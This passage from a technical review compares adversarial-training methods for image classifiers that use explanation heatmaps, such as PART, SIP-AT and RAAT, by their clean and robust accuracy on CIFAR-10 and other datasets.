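The study's main finding concerns attacks that change the heatmap but not the prediction. One such attack tries to turn the heatmap into a square, and seven people judged a sample of heatmaps to set the threshold for success. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of images against the undefended networks and on at most 0.3% after plain adversarial training, including TRADES and MART. Two defences designed to protect explanations did much worse than adversarial training. The attack succeeded on 30.8% of images against ATEX, which trains on perturbations perpendicular to the input gradient,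 and on 38.4% against CRC, which keeps explanations stable under random noise.

Training against a heatmap attack sometimes failed to protect the heatmap. X-PGD-AT networks trained against the square attack still showed the square in their heatmaps on 99.9% of images, compared with 0.2% for X-PGD-AT networks trained on ordinary attacks, which target the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear.

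According to the study's summary, all existing defences lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 22 points. In the detailed results, ATEX had the smallest drop among them, about 4 points, but its accuracy under the heatmap-preserving attack was only 2.6%. When trained against the square attack, X-TRADES reached 88.1% accuracy on clean images but 9.6% under ordinary PGD. In this study, high clean accuracy often means that the attack used in training did little to change the model's predictions.

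The dedicated methods also take longer to train. An epoch took 91 to 96 seconds with the plain methods but about 600 seconds with the heatmap versions, mainly because each training attack ran for 200 steps and differentiated the heatmap at every step.

### Accuracy with the term minus accuracy without it

The next table combines these results with the ablations from earlier sections. Each figure is the accuracy with the heatmap term minus the accuracy without it, in percentage points.

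| Heatmap term | Data and network | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Int2-Adv | MNIST, Small | −2.5 | −5.0 | PGD-200 |
| Int2-Adv | MNIST, Pool | −6.5 | +17.0 | PGD-200 |
| Int2-Adv | CIFAR-10, Small | −11.0 | +1.0 | PGD-200 |
| Int2-Adv | CIFAR-10, residual | −4.0 | +16.5 | PGD-200 |
| Attention pairing | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.3 | +2.3 | AutoAttack |
| Steadier gradient maps | CIFAR-10, small network | +0.1 | +0.1 | PGD-10 |
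| Steadier gradient maps | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.5 | +0.6 | PGD-10 |
| Grey mask in EGAT | Average of seven domains | +1.3 | −2.0 | PGD-10 |
| Text-guided maps in TGA-ZSR | CLIP, 16 datasets | +11.5 | +12.5 | PGD |
| Grad-CAM in their place | CLIP, 16 datasets | +0.05 | +0.02 | PGD |
| X-PGD-AT (near match) | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | −6.5 | −7.1 | PGD-500, heatmap preserved |
| X-TRADES (near match) | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | −1.5 | −9.2 | PGD-500, heatmap preserved |
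| X-MART (near match) | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | −4.4 | −2.4 | PGD-500, heatmap preserved |
| Heatmap transfer in AGKD-BML | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Not reported | +10.5 | PGD-20 |
| ATAT | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Not reported | Not reported | – |

The heatmap losses don't all change clean accuracy in the same direction. Accuracy falls in every Int2-Adv row and hardly changes with attention pairing or the steadier gradient maps. Only attention pairing has a robustness figure from AutoAttack.

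TGA-ZSR has by far the largest gain in clean accuracy, but it also had the most to recover, since adversarial fine-tuning had lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by almost 20 points. In a later comparison, Cui and colleagues found a gain of only two to six points. The Grad-CAM row suggests that a good teacher isn't enough on its own.

### Why the term can lower or raise clean accuracy

A mask can make a network ignore background that helps to identify the object. Suppose a classifier distinguishes boats from cars by adding up evidence from the object and from its background. For boats, the object evidence averages 1.5 and the background evidence averages 1. For cars, the averages are −1.5 and −1. Both kinds of evidence have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The sign of the object evidence alone gives the right class 93% of the time. The best weighted sum of both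 is right 96% of the time, so ignoring the background lowers accuracy by three percentage points.

The comparison reverses if the boats and cars are photographed in identical sheds, because the background evidence then averages zero. The weighted sum is right only 89% of the time, while the object evidence is still right 93% of the time. A mask can therefore lower accuracy on familiar photographs and raise it on unfamiliar ones. This fits the EGAT results, in which masks drawn by people helped on domains outside the training data. On familiar photographs, a mask can help only if the network would otherwise have learned accidental details of the backgrounds from too few examples.

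Bad target heatmaps may also lower accuracy. If an ordinary network's heatmap marks fragile evidence, a loss that preserves it works against adversarial training. In the KIT study, plain adversarial training moved the clean heatmaps away from those of the original networks by a mean squared difference of 0.036 to 0.047. When the target is the network's own heatmap, the loss may also reward consistency with heatmaps that aren't yet meaningful early in training.

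If the heatmap weight λ is too large, the model matches the target heatmaps more closely but classifies less accurately. In the tests described earlier, raising the weight in Int or IGAM mostly improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy, but on MNIST a larger weight in Int reduced both.

Hahnemann and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.5 to 8 but report results only for the selected ones, so their study doesn't show how clean accuracy depends on λ. The range excluded zero, so the search couldn't drop the heatmap loss even if that would have been best. For the networks trained on ordinary attacks, they chose the λ that gave the highest equally weighted sum of clean and robust accuracy. A rule that gave clean accuracy more weight might have selected networks that lost less of it.

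### Interpretable gradients and clean accuracy

Heatmap losses would unavoidably lower clean accuracy if clear explanations required a less accurate network. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found such a trade-off between clarity and accuracy for input gradients. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 against increasingly strong attacks, limiting either the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

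They judged the gradient maps by two retraining tests. In the first, they replaced each image's highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy should fall a lot if the map had found the important pixels. In the second, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They ran both tests with 10% to 90% of the pixels replaced and compared the results with those for randomly ranked pixels.

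Stronger training attacks generally gave better maps and lower clean accuracy. The one exception was the plain gradient of networks trained with Euclidean limits, in the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave better maps than the gradient alone. This doesn't change the network, so some improvement in explanations is possible without lowering accuracy.

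Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the attack, which affects both map quality and clean accuracy, and didn't train the maps directly. The trade-off they found therefore doesn't show that better maps cause lower accuracy. The table's experiments with steadier gradient maps did train the maps directly, and clean accuracy changed by half a point or less, but steadiness isn't the property Kim and colleagues measured.

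### Using the map to limit the training attack

Some methods keep the classification loss without adding a heatmap term, and use importance maps to set which pixels the training attack may alter and by how much. The network never has to match a target heatmap, so a wrong map affects it only through the training images.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, introduced PART, which gives less influential pixels a smaller perturbation budget. In an initial experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and trained with a budget of 12/255 in three quarters and 6/255 in the fourth. With the 6/255 quarter at the bottom right, clean accuracy was 76.77% and accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.75%. Moving it to the top left raised these to 78.00% and 47.69%. The total budget was the same in both cases, so its placement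 seems to matter.

PART uses Grad-CAM to set the perturbation budget for each region of an image. It enlarges the current network's heatmap to the size of the image, keeps the full budget of 8/255 in the highlighted regions and allows 7/255 elsewhere. The first 20 of 80 epochs use plain adversarial training, because an untrained network's heatmap doesn't yet show the important regions.

Zhang and colleagues combined PART with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10, house numbers and Tiny ImageNet. When they updated the heatmaps every epoch, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all nine combinations, and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The clean gains are well above the variation between the three runs, but several of the AutoAttack gains are not. Lowering the smaller perturbation budget below 7/255 increased clean accuracy further and slightly reduced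 robustness.

It is less certain that the heatmaps cause the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the heatmaps only every ten epochs to save time. In all nine combinations, outdated maps gave higher clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy than fresh ones. If PART raised clean accuracy by finding the right regions, outdated maps should have helped less. The outdated maps may weaken the attack more by restricting pixels that have since become important. Three CAM methods also performed almost identically.

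SIP-AT, the method by Redgrave and Czajka, does the opposite and leaves the important pixels completely unperturbed. Given a mask $M$ that is 1 at important pixels and 0 elsewhere, it replaces each training perturbation δ with

$$\delta'=(1-M)\,\delta,$$

multiplied pixel by pixel. The automatic masks select the fewest colour values that account for at least half the total size of a trained network's input gradient. For the birds, Redgrave and Czajka also used outlines drawn by people.

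The reasoning behind SIP-AT follows the theory that adversarial training makes networks give up features that predict the class but are easy to attack. SIP-AT leaves part of each image intact during training, which lets the network keep some of those features. At test time, however, the attacker can change every pixel, including those SIP-AT protected, so the network relies on features it never learned to defend.

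The table shows percentage-point differences from plain adversarial training in Redgrave and Czajka's tests, for clean accuracy and for accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The SIP-AT results use automatic masks. Friendly adversarial training (FAT), a 2020 method that uses no maps, trains on perturbations that only just fool the network.

| Data and network | PART, clean / robust | SIP-AT, clean / robust | FAT, clean / robust |
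|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +5.6 / +6.5 | +8.0 / +6.7 | +5.2 / −5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | −5.4 / −11.7 | +2.2 / −9.0 | −0.4 / −21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −1.1 / −0.3 | +5.0 / −3.0 | +4.3 / −3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | −5.6 / −2.5 | +6.5 / −4.2 | +5.6 / −1.7 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | +12.1 / −0.4 | +22.6 / −3.0 | +18.6 / +1.0 |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | +13.3 / −0.8 | +25.9 / −4.0 | +23.2 / +2.2 |

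SIP-AT raises clean accuracy in all six cases and lowers robust accuracy in five. PART is worse than plain adversarial training on both measures in three cases, so the gains Zhang and colleagues found don't carry over reliably to another group's training settings.

FAT achieves much of SIP-AT's gain without using any map. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the two methods are within a point of each other on both clean and robust accuracy. On the birds, SIP-AT with human outlines beats plain adversarial training by 17.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 in robust accuracy with ResNet-50, and by 20.9 and 1.0 with DenseNet-121. FAT is slightly better than SIP-AT on both measures with both networks. SIP-AT clearly beats FAT only on CIFAR-10. Much of the improvement in clean accuracy may therefore come from a weaker training attack, and less of it from the choice of pixels.

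Redgrave and Czajka argue that resisting small perturbations matters more, because people can notice large ones. They showed 330 participants clean and attacked bird photographs. Participants spotted over 80% of those attacked at 8/255 and missed almost all at 1/255. At the smaller budget, SIP-AT with automatic masks reached 43.97% robust accuracy on ResNet-50, compared with 27.79% for plain adversarial training. Most of this advantage comes from SIP-AT's higher clean accuracy, since its robust accuracy is 77% of its clean accuracy, compared with 80% for adversarial training. FAT again does equally well, at 43.95%. The argument also depends on someone looking at the images, and in many automatic systems no one does.

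### Improving the trade-off without heatmaps

RAAT, the 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, also weakens part of the training attack, but for selected images instead of selected pixels. Based on their experiment described earlier, it reduces the perturbation only for images near the decision boundary.

RAAT adds a consistency term that resembles EGAT's mixup term, with class probabilities in place of heatmaps. It makes two randomly altered versions of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It then blends the attacked versions in proportions $b$ and $1-b$ and penalises the difference between

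$$f_\theta\big(b\,x_1'+(1-b)\,x_2'\big)\quad\text{and}\quad b\,f_\theta(x_1)+(1-b)\,f_\theta(x_2).$$

If the network gives the two unattacked versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for "dog", an equal blend of the attacked versions should get 0.8. Wang and colleagues reason that a robust network must keep its final answer under attack but doesn't have to respond identically to every perturbed version. Forcing the responses to be too similar makes the boundary between classes needlessly complicated. They also prove that the term penalises the network's derivatives of all orders, which favours functions that change smoothly.

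The final table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, each with the baseline from its own paper. All methods and baselines use ResNet-18 except RAAT and its baseline, which use the closely related PreActResNet-18. RAAT's baseline is the adversarial training with averaged parameters described earlier.

| Method | Baseline, clean | Baseline, AutoAttack | Method, clean | Method, AutoAttack |
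|---|---|---|---|---|
| PART | 82.58% | 41.63% | 83.42% | 41.74% |
| PART with TRADES | 78.16% | 45.05% | 79.36% | 45.97% |
| SIP-AT | 74.39% | 28.40% | 82.34% | 35.10% |
| RAAT | 83.50% | 49.89% | 82.76% | 51.65% |

RAAT gains 1.8 points of robustness and loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy, while PART mostly gains clean accuracy. The baselines differ from each other by more than either method improves on its own baseline. Even the plain TRADES network in the 2026 baselines given earlier has higher clean accuracy and robustness than PART with TRADES. RAAT's baseline, which uses no heatmap or new loss, has higher clean accuracy than either version of PART and is far more robust.
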